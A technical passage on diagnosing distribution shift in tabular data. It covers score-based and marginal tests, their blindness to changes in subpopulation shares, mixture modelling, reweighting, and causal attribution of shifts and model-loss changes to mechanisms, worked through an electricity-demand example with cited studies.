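The mean of each feature rises from 0.9 to 2.1. Each feature has a variance of 2.89 in both samples (1 within the groups plus 3² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.89 between them), so its mean rises by about 0.7 standard deviations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is 0.35 for every feature, above the threshold of 0.061 for 1,000 rows in each sample, so testing each feature separately flags all ten.

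The Gaussian score test gives nearly the opposite result. Any two features have a covariance of 1.89, so both samples have the covariance matrix Σ = I + 1.89·11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ten ones. With equal covariances, the score difference is Σ⁻¹ times the mean shift. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse for d features:

(I + c·11ᵀ)⁻¹ = I − [c/(1 + cd)]·11ᵀ.

Here c = 1.89 and d = 10, so 1 + cd = 19.9. If all ten means rise by 1.2, each component of the score difference is

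1.2 × (1 − 10 × 1.89/19.9) = 1.2/19.9 = 0.06.

If only one feature had risen by 1.2, its component would be

1.2 × (1 − 1.89/19.9) = 1.09,

which is 18 times as large. The reason is that the features are correlated. When the other nine rise by 1.2 each, the fitted Gaussian predicts a rise of 1.13 in the tenth, which leaves little to explain.

A squared score difference of 0.06² = 0.0036 is hard to detect in real samples because sampling noise adds about 0.02 with 1,000 rows on each side. The component also shrinks as the table grows, to 0.003 with 200 such features. It is larger when the covariances change too. If group B's share rises from 5% to 25%, the expected squared difference over the query rows is 0.045 for each feature, but a fault that moved one feature's mean by the same amount would give that feature 0.30.

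The exact full conditionals change even less than the Gaussian model suggests. Given the other nine features, feature j follows N(0, 1) if the row belongs to group A and N(3, 1) if it belongs to group B. The log odds of group B are

log(π_B/π_A) + 3 Σ_{k≠j} (xₖ − 1.5).

The change in shares moves the first term from −0.85 to 0.85. The second term averages −40.5 in group A and 40.5 in group B, with a standard deviation of 9 in each, so the nine features almost always identify the row's group. On average, the probability of group B given those features changes by only about 5 in a million.

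This insensitivity can be useful. Suppose that a fault subtracts 1.2 from one column while group B grows. That column's mean does not change, and its D is 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the nine healthy columns, so a ranking by D puts the faulty column last. The score test puts it first, because its Gaussian score difference is 1.03, compared with 0.17 for each of the others. The engineer therefore needs the conditional test to find the fault and a separate test to find the change in the mix.

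### Changes that keep the means and covariances

The Gaussian model detected the growth of group B only weakly. It misses any change that leaves the means and covariances the same, as it did with the household that uses electricity for both heating and cooling. This can happen even with a single feature. Suppose the feature follows N(0, 1) in the reference data. In the query data, half the rows come from a group centred at −0.95 and half from one centred at 0.95, each with variance 0.0975. The mean is still 0, and the variance is still 0.95² + 0.0975 = 1.

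The distributions are nonetheless easy to tell apart. About 24% of the reference values lie between −0.3 and 0.3, but only 2% of the query values do, and D is 0.16. A simple test of the marginal distribution would detect the change with 1,000 rows in each sample.

A change in the mix of subpopulations can also leave the overall mean and variance unchanged, so a Gaussian test can miss it. This happens when two kinds of customer follow different distributions with the same mean and variance. An engineer can run a marginal test alongside the Gaussian one to catch the change, but the marginal test will not help if the groups differ only in how their features depend on each other.

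### Scores and the shares of distant groups

A more flexible density model, such as the normalising flow that Kulinski and colleagues tried, could fix the Gaussian model's problem with moments. But a test that still compares scores can become worse at detecting a change in the mix when the model improves.

Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, explain why. The score of a mixture is a weighted average of the scores of its groups,

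s(x) = Σₖ P(k | x) sₖ(x),

where sₖ is the score of group k and P(k | x) is the probability that a row with values x came from it. If the groups are far apart, this probability is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every row, whatever the shares are. The score then equals that of the row's own group. The shares affect it only in the gap between groups, where there are almost no rows. The same argument applies to any number of groups and does not require them to be Gaussian.

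In one of their examples, two isolated, normally distributed groups have equal shares. Changing the shares to 40% and 60% gives a Fisher divergence of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. Even when one group's share falls to 0.1%, the divergence is only 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. For a change from 30% to 70%, the Kullback–Leibler divergence approaches 0.34 as the groups move apart, while the Fisher divergence approaches zero.

Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, prove that the problem remains even when the computation is exact. If the groups have no values in common and are separated by a gap of zero density, the Fisher divergence can be exactly zero between two mixtures that combine them in different proportions, because the slopes of the log density on either side of the gap do not depend on how much of the data lies there. A flow fitted by maximum likelihood may learn these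 proportions correctly, but taking the gradient of its log density discards them.

The same problem occurs with count data. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) replaces the gradient with a version for discrete data and applies it to a mixture of two Poisson distributions. The divergence identified the correct shares when the two distributions overlapped, but when they were far apart it was almost constant whatever the shares were. Using second derivatives does not help either, according to *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026).

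### Restoring the score's sensitivity

Zhang and colleagues fill the gap by mixing both distributions with the same broad density m, then comparing the scores of βp + (1 − β)m and βq + (1 − β)m, with β between 0 and 1. For two groups at −5 and 5 with variance 1, they use β = 0.5 and m = N(0, 9), and the divergence is smallest at the correct shares. They also train a neural density model on four isolated groups with shares of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution is 3.52 with the ordinary method and 0.17 with the new one. The user has to choose m and β, and the researchers leave a theory for choosing β to future work.

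Another remedy is to add random noise to every row until the groups overlap. Noise leaves the groups' shares unchanged, and the score depends on the shares wherever the groups overlap. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, use this to explain why image generators trained at many noise levels can reproduce the right shares. They trained a model on compressed images of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of them ones. The share of ones in the generated images had a relative error of 1%. When they changed the noise levels used for generation so that the scores carried a tenth as much information about the share, the error rose to 31%, though the images looked as good as before. Their quantitative guarantee covers only mixtures of two Gaussian groups.

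*Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) notes that, at any fixed noise level, the score can become less sensitive to the shares as the groups move further apart. Noise also makes faults harder to detect. In the ten-feature example, noise with a standard deviation of 3 would make the groups overlap, but it would reduce an offset of 1.2 in one column from 1.14 conditional standard deviations to 0.37.

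Wenliang and Kanagawa combined noise with *tempering*, which flattens the model's density by raising it to a power below 1. The resulting measure depended more strongly on the shares than before but still could not reliably identify the correct shares. They also showed that tempering alone does not preserve the shares.

None of these remedies can attribute the shift to a particular feature. The ten features in the example are interchangeable, so if m also treats them alike, all ten statistics rise by the same amount.

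### Full conditionals with no feature to name

Replacing the score with a different divergence does not solve this either. Comparing three changes separates the problems. The statistics in the table use exact distributions, except for the Gaussian fit.

| Change | Gaussian score | Exact score | KS statistic on exact full conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, from N(0, 1) to groups at ±0.95 | Misses it | Detects it | 0.16 |
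| One feature, groups at ±5 with variance 1, share from 30% to 70% | Detects it | Expected squared difference of 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.40 |
| Ten features, means 3 apart, share from 30% to 70% | Difference of 0.06 for each feature | Expected squared difference of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for each feature | Practically zero |

With only one feature, the full conditional is the marginal distribution, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic detects the change in shares that the exact score misses. The mean rises by 0.85 standard deviations, so the Gaussian test also detects the change, and its crude density model does better here than a perfect one.

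With ten features, no choice of divergence helps, because the full conditionals themselves hardly change. Strictly, all ten conditionals have changed, so the minimal drift-inducing set contains all ten features. In practice, a few columns are enough to identify the group, and given those columns, the rest have almost the same distribution as before. Many short lists of columns explain the shift about equally well, and none of those columns needs repair.

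The result depends on how the groups differ. If flats and houses differed only in floor area, the full conditional of floor area would change a lot and the test would flag that column. This would describe the shift well, but the floor areas in the column would be correct.

### Signs that the mix has changed

One sign of a change in the mix is that the total variation distance falls little when a program removes columns in rounds, as DF-Locate by Barrabés and colleagues does. In the ten-feature example, the distance is 0.40 with all ten columns, 0.40 with any five, and 0.35 with only one. If the cause were instead an offset of 1.2 in one column, the distance would start at 0.45 and fall to zero when the program removed that column.

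A flat curve is only a hint that the mix of subpopulations has changed, because the curve would also be flat if a broken meter fed most of the columns or if cold weather had shifted the values in all of them.

The more direct check is to find the groups and compare their shares and their centres separately. If only the shares have changed, the shift is a mixture-rate change. If one column has moved by the same amount in every group, a fault in that column is more likely. The simplest way to compare the shares is to pool the reference and query rows, cluster them, and count the rows from each sample in each cluster. In the example, 1,000 rows from each sample would give about 300 and 700 rows in group B, and a chi-square statistic of 320, far above the 5% threshold. The engineer then tests each feature within each cluster.

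*Test for the statistical significance of a treatment effect* (2012) uses simulations to show how tests can fail without this step. In one, a feature has groups centred at 0 and 3, and their shares change from 25% and 75% to 75% and 25% while the groups stay in place. A t-test, a rank test and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test all wrongly detected a shift in location in all 100 repetitions. In another simulation the groups did move, but the t-test and the rank test never detected the shift, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected it in only 39 of 100 repetitions.

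Clustering works less well when the groups overlap. Suppose the table has one feature, with group A centred at 0 and group B at 3, and the program splits the rows at 1.5. In the reference data, 14% of the rows above the split belong to group A. After group B grows to 70% of all rows, only 3% do. This change raises the mean of the upper cluster from 2.97 to 3.10 although neither group has moved, and with enough rows a test within the cluster will report a fault.

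### Modelling shares and locations separately

A statistical model can represent both kinds of change and allow for uncertainty about which group a row belongs to. Soriano and Ma (2018), in *Mixture modeling on related samples by ψ-stick breaking and kernel perturbation*, developed one for blood tests, where each row is a cell and each group is a cell type. Their model fits all the samples together, so that group k means the same thing in each. It divides the groups into those with constant shares and those with varying shares. In sample s, the share of group k is

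- ρ·wₖ if the share is the same in all samples
- (1 − ρ)·wₛₖ if it varies.

The w values add up to 1 within each category, so ρ is the fraction of the data in groups whose shares stay constant. Separately, the model allows a group's centre to differ slightly between samples, by an amount that depends on a parameter ε. An estimate of ρ close to 1 means there is no evidence that the shares differ, whether or not the centres have moved.

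Soriano and Ma tried this on one patient's blood, which a laboratory had divided into three samples and processed separately. They used 5,000 cells from each sample and six measurements per cell. The estimate of ρ was close to 1, as it should be for identical blood, while ε was clearly above zero because of small differences in processing. In a second dataset, the laboratory had left one sample untreated and stimulated the other two in different ways. The estimate of ρ was then about 0.6, which indicates that the shares of some cell types differed.

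For a monitoring program, the estimated centres are as useful as ρ. If a fault adds 1.2 to one column, the centres of both groups should move by about 1.2 in that column and stay the same in the other nine. If only the mix has changed, none of the centres should move.

The model assumes that each group is normally distributed, with the same covariance matrix in every sample. A meter that becomes noisier violates this assumption, and the model might account for the extra spread by adding groups or changing their shares. The model works best when some shares stay constant. In a simulation where every share changed, it estimated the distributions less accurately than a method that fitted each sample separately. With only two groups, as in the ten-feature example, a change in one share always changes the other.

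Soriano and Ma also compared their model with an older one that cannot vary a group's share without also varying its location. Their model detected differences better in all four kinds of simulated data. But the statistic they used combines changes in shares and locations, so these results do not show how reliably ρ alone distinguishes a change in the mix from a fault.

A model can distinguish a change in the mix of groups from other shifts only if the number of groups is limited. If an engineer divided the range of the data into thousands of small cells and treated each one as a group, almost any shift, including one caused by a faulty thermometer, would look like a change in the groups' shares. The groups need to correspond to real categories outside the data, such as types of dwelling, or at least be few and clearly separated.

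### Reweighting the groups and testing again

Once the engineer knows the shares, she can remove the effect of the mix and test for what remains. She gives each reference row the weight

w(x) = Σₖ P(k | x) π′ₖ/πₖ.

If only the shares have changed, this weight equals q(x)/p(x), so the weighted reference data have the same distribution as the query data. In the example, rows from group B get a weight of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and rows from group A get a weight of 0.43. If a column still differs after weighting, something other than the change in shares must explain the difference.

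Uneven weights make estimates less precise. With these weights, 1,000 reference rows give about as much precision as 570 equally weighted ones. If a group had grown from 1% to 50%, 1,000 rows would give only as much as about 40. Reweighting cannot account for a new group that is absent from the reference data, but the engineer can compare that group's centre with those of the known groups. If it matches one of them in every column but one, she should first check the device that produces that column, though a new kind of customer could also differ in a single feature.

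Errors in the estimated weights can also cause false alarms. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, simulated two Gaussian groups in two dimensions and let their shares vary. As a baseline, they resampled the reference data to match the query data's mix and then ran an ordinary MMD test. The p-values were unreliable, even with larger samples. Cobb and Van Looveren attribute this to imperfect density estimates, whose errors become easier to detect as the sample grows.

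Their own method works as follows.

1. Fit a Gaussian mixture and calculate each row's probability of belonging to group 1. This probability is the row's *context*.
2. Set aside some of the query rows. For each of their contexts, calculate a weighted MMD in which rows with similar contexts count most, and average the results.
3. Train a classifier to predict from the context alone whether a row is from the reference or the query data.
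4. Reassign the rows to the two samples at random, using the classifier's probabilities, and recalculate the statistic. Repeat this many times to get a p-value.

Step 4 preserves any difference in the mix, so only changes within the groups count as evidence. In the simulation, the method kept its false-alarm rate when the groups' shares changed. It was better than the baseline at detecting a group that had moved by 0.6 standard deviations or whose spread had halved. Like reweighting, it requires every group in the query data to appear in the reference data.

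The result is again a single number for all the features, but the user chooses which quantity to compare, so the engineer can test one column at a time and correct for multiple testing. She should then calculate the context from the other columns. Otherwise, a faulty reading could move a row into the wrong group, and the test would count part of the fault as a change in the mix. Leaving out one column loses almost no information when the other nine identify the group, but in a table with only two columns, the remaining column may not be enough to identify it.

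### Describing a shift by cluster

Sometimes the engineer needs a description of the shift rather than a test for it. Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift as a *transport map*, a rule that moves each reference row so that the moved rows resemble the query data. They propose two simple kinds of map, because unrestricted maps can be too complicated to understand. A *k-sparse* map changes at most k features. A *k-cluster* map divides the rows into k clusters and moves all the rows in a cluster by the same amount.

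To find a k-cluster map, their program first pairs reference rows with query rows so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. It then clusters the pairs and reports how far the average moves in each cluster. A score called *PercentExplained* measures the fit:

1 − W²(moved reference data, query data)/W²(reference data, query data),

where W² is the smallest average squared distance that rows must travel to turn one sample into the other. The user increases k until the fit is good enough or the description becomes too long.

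An example with US census data compared men with women on age, education and income. On average, women were 20 percentage points less likely to earn over $50,000. A map with four clusters showed that the gap was largest among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share of high earners was nearly 100% for men and 38% for women. Neither the difference in means nor the importance scores of a classifier revealed this.

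This kind of map works well for groups that move, but it has no term for a change in each group's share of the rows. In the ten-feature example, moving each group by one fixed amount still leaves 70% of the rows in one group and 30% in the other. With more clusters, the map can split group A and move about 40% of all the rows towards group B, by roughly 2.6 units in every feature. PercentExplained would be high, but the map would suggest that thousands of customers had changed in all ten features, when the supplier actually has different customers.

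Kulinski and Inouye cluster the pairs together because a program that clusters the two samples separately may match the wrong clusters if the groups' sizes have changed. They also warn that the clusters may be meaningless if the data contain no natural groups, and that the results depend on the features' units. The time needed for pairing grows at least with the square of the number of rows, so the step is practical only for thousands of rows.

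A table of each group's share and centre in the two samples better describes a change in the mix. If the centres have also moved, the engineer can first resample the reference rows, using weights that match the new shares, and then fit a k-cluster map to the remaining difference.

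## Tracing a change to its source with a causal graph

In the three-column example, the engineer can single out the faulty heating meter by using the causal graph cold → heating → bill to check which variable now depends differently on its direct causes. Testing the marginals or the full conditionals would not single it out.

### Dividing the divergence among mechanisms

Let paⱼ be the values of the direct causes of feature j. If the graph is correct and no unrecorded variable affects two of the columns, each joint distribution is a product of mechanisms:

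p(x) = Πⱼ p(xⱼ | paⱼ) and q(x) = Πⱼ q(xⱼ | paⱼ).

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so averaging log(q/p) over the query distribution gives one term per mechanism:

D(q‖p) = Σⱼ E_q[log(q(xⱼ | paⱼ) / p(xⱼ | paⱼ))].

Each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old mechanisms, averaged over the query values of the direct causes, so an unchanged mechanism contributes zero.

In the example, only the heating mechanism changes. Its log ratio is x₂ − x₁ − ½, and x₂ − x₁ averages 1 in the query data, so its term is ½. The other two terms are 0, which identifies X₂, the heating reading, as the source of the shift.

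The size of a term also depends on conditions during the query period. Suppose the meter adds one unit only on days when coldness exceeds 1. The same fault then produces a term of 0.08 if the weather has its usual distribution, but 0.25 if the average day is one unit colder. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and consider it hard or impossible to avoid.

### Explaining a change in one column

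The engineer often wants to explain a change in one column, such as a rise in the average bill. Budhathoki and colleagues do this by replacing the reference mechanisms with the query mechanisms one at a time and recording how much the average bill changes at each step.

The change attributed to each mechanism can depend on the order in which we replace them. Suppose the average day becomes one unit colder, and a fault makes the heating reading rise by two units instead of one for each unit of cold. The average bill rises from 0 to 2. If we replace the weather mechanism first, it adds 1, and the heating mechanism then adds another 1. If we replace the heating mechanism first, it adds nothing, because the average coldness is still 0, and the weather mechanism then adds 2.

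The *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, averages over all orders. Let v(T) be the change in the target when the mechanisms in the set T come from the query data and the rest from the reference data. With n variables, the contribution of variable j is

φⱼ = Σ_T [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)] / [n · C(n − 1, |T|)],

where the sum runs over all sets T that do not contain j, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets of the same size. In the example, cold contributes 1.5, heating 0.5 and the bill's own mechanism 0, which add up to the total rise of 2.

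In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), two of whom also developed the original method, object that this average includes impossible orders when the variables have only one causal order. Using only that order would give cold and heating 1 each. However, mechanisms need not change in causal order. If the meter failed before the cold spell, replacing its mechanism first would match the actual events. The engineer should therefore treat the exact split as a convention when changes interact.

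Contributions can be negative. Suppose the original fault adds one unit to heating while the weather becomes half a unit milder. The average bill rises by 0.5, with heating contributing 1 and the weather −0.5. If the target is instead the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the bill's marginal distribution, heating contributes 0.083 and the weather −0.042, because the mild weather brings the distribution of bills back towards the reference.

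Budhathoki and colleagues estimate the contributions from samples as follows.

1. For each column, test whether the sample a row came from is independent of the column's value, given its direct causes. They use a kernel test that does not assume a particular form of dependence.
2. If the test finds no change, fit one mechanism to the pooled rows and set its contribution to zero. Two separate fits would differ by chance and give a healthy column some of the blame.
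3. If the test finds a change, fit a mechanism to each sample, for example a regression with its residuals.
4. Simulate rows from the combinations of old and new mechanisms, measure the target each time and calculate the Shapley values.

With n columns there are 2ⁿ combinations, but unchanged mechanisms make no difference to the target. If only five mechanisms have changed, 32 combinations are enough.

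In the researchers' simulations, one to four independent inputs affected a target, and random offsets of equal size shifted some of the variables. With linear regression, 500 rows per sample and offsets between 1 and 5, the errors in the contributions added up to 0.29 on average. Gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible regression method, were less accurate, and their errors grew with the size of the offset. The conditions were favourable because the method received the correct graph. Each contribution also equalled the variable's own offset regardless of the order in which the variables were changed, so the simulations did not test how well the method handles interacting changes.

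They also compared the incomes of men and women using 30,718 records from a 1994 US census dataset. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect whether a person earns over $50,000. Differences in occupation between men and women with the same education accounted for nearly all of the difference in average income, while education and the income mechanism contributed almost nothing.

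This result implies that men and women with the same education and occupation were about equally likely to earn over $50,000. The researchers support this by showing that men and women with bachelor's degrees have different occupations, but they do not show that men and women in the same occupation have similar incomes. The graph also omits variables such as hours worked, so the method would attribute their effects to the mechanisms of the columns they influence.

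The method can be slow and needs enough rows to fit every changed mechanism. Zhou and colleagues report that a graph with 34 variables and a year of daily data took minutes to analyse, and over ten minutes with confidence intervals. They compared whole years of data from an online shop because comparisons between months were too noisy to be statistically significant.

### What a wrong graph does

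We can test how much the answer depends on the graph by keeping the original meter fault and changing one assumption at a time. The table gives the results with unlimited data, each in the order cold, heating, bill.

| Situation | Divergence terms | Contributions to the rise in the average bill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | 0, 0.50, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Arrow from heating to bill missing | 0, 0.50, 0.17 | 0, 0, 1 |
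| Arrow between cold and heating reversed | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Unrecorded common cause of heating and bill | 0, 0.50, 0.08 | 0, 1.5, −0.5 |

If the graph omits the arrow from heating to the bill, the bill appears to have changed by itself. The divergence still identifies heating as the larger source, but the analysis of the average bill attributes the entire rise to the billing system. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the method ranked the causes correctly with the correct graph but failed when edges were missing or the graph was otherwise wrong.

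An unnecessary arrow does less harm than a missing one. If the engineer adds an arrow from cold to the bill, the bill's distribution given both cold and heating is still the same in the two samples, so its term remains zero. However, the model is larger and needs more data. When Budhathoki and colleagues learned which census variables to connect, they used a significance level of 0.2 rather than 0.05 because this produces more connections and is less likely to miss a real one.

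If the arrow between cold and heating is reversed, the working thermometer appears as likely to be at fault as the faulty meter. This mistake cannot be detected from the data, as with the fully reversed graph earlier. The explanation of the average bill is still correct because the arrow from heating to the bill points the right way.

For the last row of the table, suppose the household habits that increase heating also increase other charges, so X₃ = X₂ + ε₂ + ε₃. In the reference data, a high heating reading partly indicates such habits. After the fault, the same reading indicates them less strongly, so the distribution of the bill given heating changes even though billing works as before. Here the engineer can detect that the graph is wrong because cold and the bill are not independent given heating.

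A change in the mix of subpopulations can have a similar effect. If the table does not record dwelling type, it is a hidden common cause of many columns. When its distribution changes, the mechanism of each column that depends directly on it may appear to have changed.

### Finding changed mechanisms without a given graph

An engineer without a causal graph can first learn one from data. Song, Mueller and Manatakis (2026) do this in *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions*, then apply Shapley attribution and search for the variables that best explain the shift. In simulations with 100 variables, they directly altered 1, 5 or 10 and told the program how many. It found about 100%, 98% and 95% of the altered variables, respectively, compared with 60%, 40% and 24% for a ranking by marginal shift.

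They then tested it on 36 genes in melanoma cells, using 5,039 unaltered cells and three groups of 132 to 170 cells, each with one gene switched off. The program ranked the correct gene first in all three groups. But these are relatively easy cases, because switching off a gene directly changes that gene's measurement. Song and colleagues note that the results depend on the quality of the learned graph.

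Other methods look directly for differences between the two graphs. *Direct Estimation of Differences in Causal Graphs* (Wang, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) presents DCI, which assumes linear relations, normally distributed noise and the same causal order in both samples. For each pair of columns, DCI regresses one on the other and various sets of further columns. It discards the pair if the other column's coefficient is the same in both samples for at least one set. It then looks for unchanged residual variances to decide the direction of the remaining arrows.

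In simulations with 10 variables and 1,000 or 10,000 rows, DCI recovered the exact difference more often than learning two graphs separately and comparing them. But it would miss the original meter fault, because adding one unit to every heating reading changes neither a coefficient nor a variance. The engineer would also have to compare the intercepts. DCI can also be slow. *Direct Learning with Guarantees of the Difference DAG Between Structural Equation Models* (2019) proves that in the worst case the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of variables, even when few relations have changed.

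*Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting* (2026) justifies assuming a shared causal order on the grounds that an intervention cannot give a variable new causes. But a software bug can, for example by copying the bill into the heating column.

*Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (Squires, Wang and Uhler, 2019) introduces UT-IGSP, a method that does not assume that relations are linear. It searches over causal orders and learns the graph and the changed variables together. With enough data, it finds all the changed variables, provided that each one's distribution differs between the samples no matter which other variables, if any, we condition on.

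Replayed readings violate this condition because their marginal distribution stays the same. Squires and colleagues give a similar example, restated here with cold (x₁) and heating (x₂). The mechanism of heating changes from N(x₁, 1) to N(0.5x₁, 1.75), so heating still has variance 2. If we reverse the arrow, the same shift becomes a change in the mechanism of cold from N(0.5x₂, 0.5) to N(0.25x₂, 0.875), and heating's marginal distribution is unchanged. Both explanations fit both samples exactly, but they identify different variables as the source of the shift.

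*iSCAN* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2023) uses the derivative of the score to find changed mechanisms. It first looks for a *leaf*, a variable that does not affect any other. With normally distributed noise of variance σ², the derivative of a leaf's score with respect to its own value is −1/σ² in every row. The derivative is also constant in the pooled data if the leaf's mechanism is the same in both samples, but it varies if the mechanism has changed, because the pooled density then mixes two different curves. The program records the result, removes the leaf and repeats the test on the remaining variables.

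This method requires every causal effect to be nonlinear and assumes there are no hidden common causes. In the linear heating example, the derivatives are −2 for cold, −2 for heating and −1 for the bill. All three are constant within each sample, so every variable looks like a leaf. In the pooled data, only the derivatives for cold and heating vary, so the method would flag both, which is the same tie as in the score test.

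iSCAN had the highest F1 scores in its main simulations, which used 10 to 50 variables and 500 rows per sample. With randomly generated smooth functions, it sometimes had lower precision than DCI on sparse graphs but always had higher recall. The researchers attribute the lower precision to the rule that decides how many variables to flag. When they looked only at the top-ranked variables, precision exceeded 80% in most settings. The running time grows with the cube of the number of rows, so ten times as many rows take about 1,000 times as long.

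*Identifying Causal Mechanism Shifts Under Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise* (Xia, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the noise be normal. Its method, CMSI, predicts each variable from all the others and checks whether the variable's score depends only on the prediction error, which is true only of leaves. It then repeats the check on the pooled data to see whether the leaf's mechanism has changed. CMSI had the highest F1 score in most of the paper's simulations, which covered six noise distributions. However, its guarantee excludes cases in which only the noise changes, such as when a meter becomes less precise.

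The simulated changes may have been easy to find. In their main simulations, both teams used the term 4cos(2x² − 3x) in one sample and removed it or replaced it with sin(x²) in the other. If x is a standard normal cause and the noise has variance 1, the changed variable has a variance of about 7.2 with the cosine term and 1.2 with sin(x²). The variables it affects depend on it mostly through a sine, which limits how far the change can spread. A simple check of each column's variance might therefore have found many of the changed variables, but neither team included such a check in its comparison.

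The three methods agree only partly on real data from ovarian cancer patients, for whom nobody knows the correct list of genes. Each research team compared gene activity in two groups of patients with different survival times. All three methods highlighted the gene BIRC3, but DCI and iSCAN also highlighted PRKAR2B, while CMSI highlighted FAS.

### Using the known structure of a data pipeline

The engineer may not need to infer the graph for columns that software calculates, because *data lineage*, a record of which inputs and programs produced each output, supplies the arrows. If a program computes a 30-day average from daily heating readings, the arrow runs from the readings to the average. The engineer can then see that the average depends on the faulty readings, even though a column-by-column screen can rank the average above them.

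*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending such graphs to the whole system around a model. One map shows how the outputs of the data pipeline, the model and the application affect each other. More detailed maps show the steps inside each part and settings that affect them, such as the model version or the age of the data. A separate map describes the outside world.

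Suppose the supplier's demand forecasts shift. The engineer first applies an attribution method to the overall causal graph. If it identifies the heating feature, she uses the graph of the data pipeline to check whether a failed job or a new unit conversion explains the change. If the shift is already present in the first stored readings, she uses the graph of the outside world to check whether colder weather explains it. If it doesn't, the cause remains undetermined and could still be a fault.

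Leest and colleagues illustrate this procedure with hypothetical scenarios and leave experiments to future work. The procedure requires records that connect individual inputs, predictions and decisions, but existing lineage tools usually track whole tables or columns.

Lineage is most trustworthy when the software records what it read and which settings it used. A log of each run could reveal a bug that copies the bill into the heating column, which a hand-drawn diagram would miss. Many pipeline steps always give the same output for the same input. For these steps, the engineer can rerun the old version on the new inputs and compare its output with the current output row by row, without estimating a distribution. One unexplained mismatch shows that the step has changed.

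The record starts with the first reading, so it cannot show whether that reading is correct. If a thermometer sends false temperatures, every later step may work exactly as before. The engineer needs an outside check, such as readings from a nearby weather station, to tell a faulty thermometer from a real change in the weather.

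## Finding which changes hurt the model

Knowing where each change began isn't enough to decide which one to fix first, because a small change can severely reduce the forecasts' accuracy even when a larger one doesn't affect it.

### Large shifts without harm and small shifts with it

Suppose the electricity supplier's model forecasts demand as 3C, where C is how cold it is outside, and ignores the age of the building. In the reference data, both features follow N(0, 1). True demand is 3C plus noise with variance 1, so the model's mean squared error is 1. The table shows what happens after four changes, each made on its own.

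| Change | KS statistic of the affected column | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A database error raises building age by 2 standard deviations | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| The thermometer reads 0.3 standard deviations too cold | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| The weather really is 0.3 standard deviations colder | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Better insulation lowers true demand to 2C plus noise | 0 | 2.00 |

The age column shifts the most but adds no error, because the model gives it no weight. The thermometer fault adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to every forecast, which raises the error by 0.9² = 0.81. With very fine bins, the thermometer's PSI would be 0.09, below the usual cut-off of 0.10, while the age column's would be 4. Real cold weather shifts the temperature column by the same amount as the fault but doesn't raise the error, because demand rises too. Insulation, a concept shift, doubles the error without changing any input column.

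The same mismatch occurs in real data. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares a tumour classifier's results at two new sites. The inputs had shifted a lot at both, but performance dropped substantially at only one.

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) simulated a feature that shifted by about 0.7 standard deviations but affected neither the model nor the label. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the score test by Kulinski and colleagues both flagged this feature. They were correct to do so, since they test whether a feature changed, but the result doesn't help explain the loss of accuracy.

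### Dividing a measured loss among mechanisms

If the engineer has labels for the query data, she can measure the rise in error and divide it among its causes. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) use Shapley averaging to divide the change in the model's average loss among the mechanisms of a causal graph.

This requires the loss under combinations that never occurred, such as the new weather with the old insulation. They estimate it by giving the reference rows different weights. For the mechanism of feature j with direct causes paⱼ, the weight is

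w = [P(query | xⱼ, paⱼ) / P(reference | xⱼ, paⱼ)] × [P(reference | paⱼ) / P(query | paⱼ)].

Two classifiers supply these probabilities by predicting which sample a row came from. One uses the feature and its causes, and the other uses only the causes. The program replaces several mechanisms at once by multiplying their weights.

Suppose the average day becomes one unit colder and insulation lowers demand to 2C plus noise. The error of the model that forecasts 3C rises from 1 to 3. The weather alone would add nothing and the insulation alone would add 1, but together they add 2, so the Shapley values are 0.5 for the weather and 1.5 for the insulation. For a model that forecasts 2C, the same changes lower the error from 2 to 1, and the Shapley values are 0.5 and −1.5. The Kullback–Leibler terms that Budhathoki and colleagues calculate are 0.5 and 1 for both models, because they depend only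 on the data.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the graph is correct and includes every relevant variable, that the mechanisms can change independently of each other, and that every query value is also possible in the reference data given its direct causes. Many faults violate the last assumption. For example, if a meter switches to watt-hours, no reference row contains such readings, so no weighting of the reference rows can reproduce them.

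The attribution can also be misleading when an instrument fails. With the thermometer fault, the households behave as before, but the method attributes the whole rise of 0.81 to a changed relation between demand and temperature unless the graph separates the true temperature from the reading.

In a hospital example, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on intensive-care patients in the Midwestern United States and tested it on 250 patients from the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew that age should matter. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase (29.5%) to the age distribution. Adding older patients to the training data then reduced the performance drop by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the merged data or on the 250 new patients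 alone. This confirms that age contributed, but its true share is unknown. The researchers also report some variance in the estimated weights.

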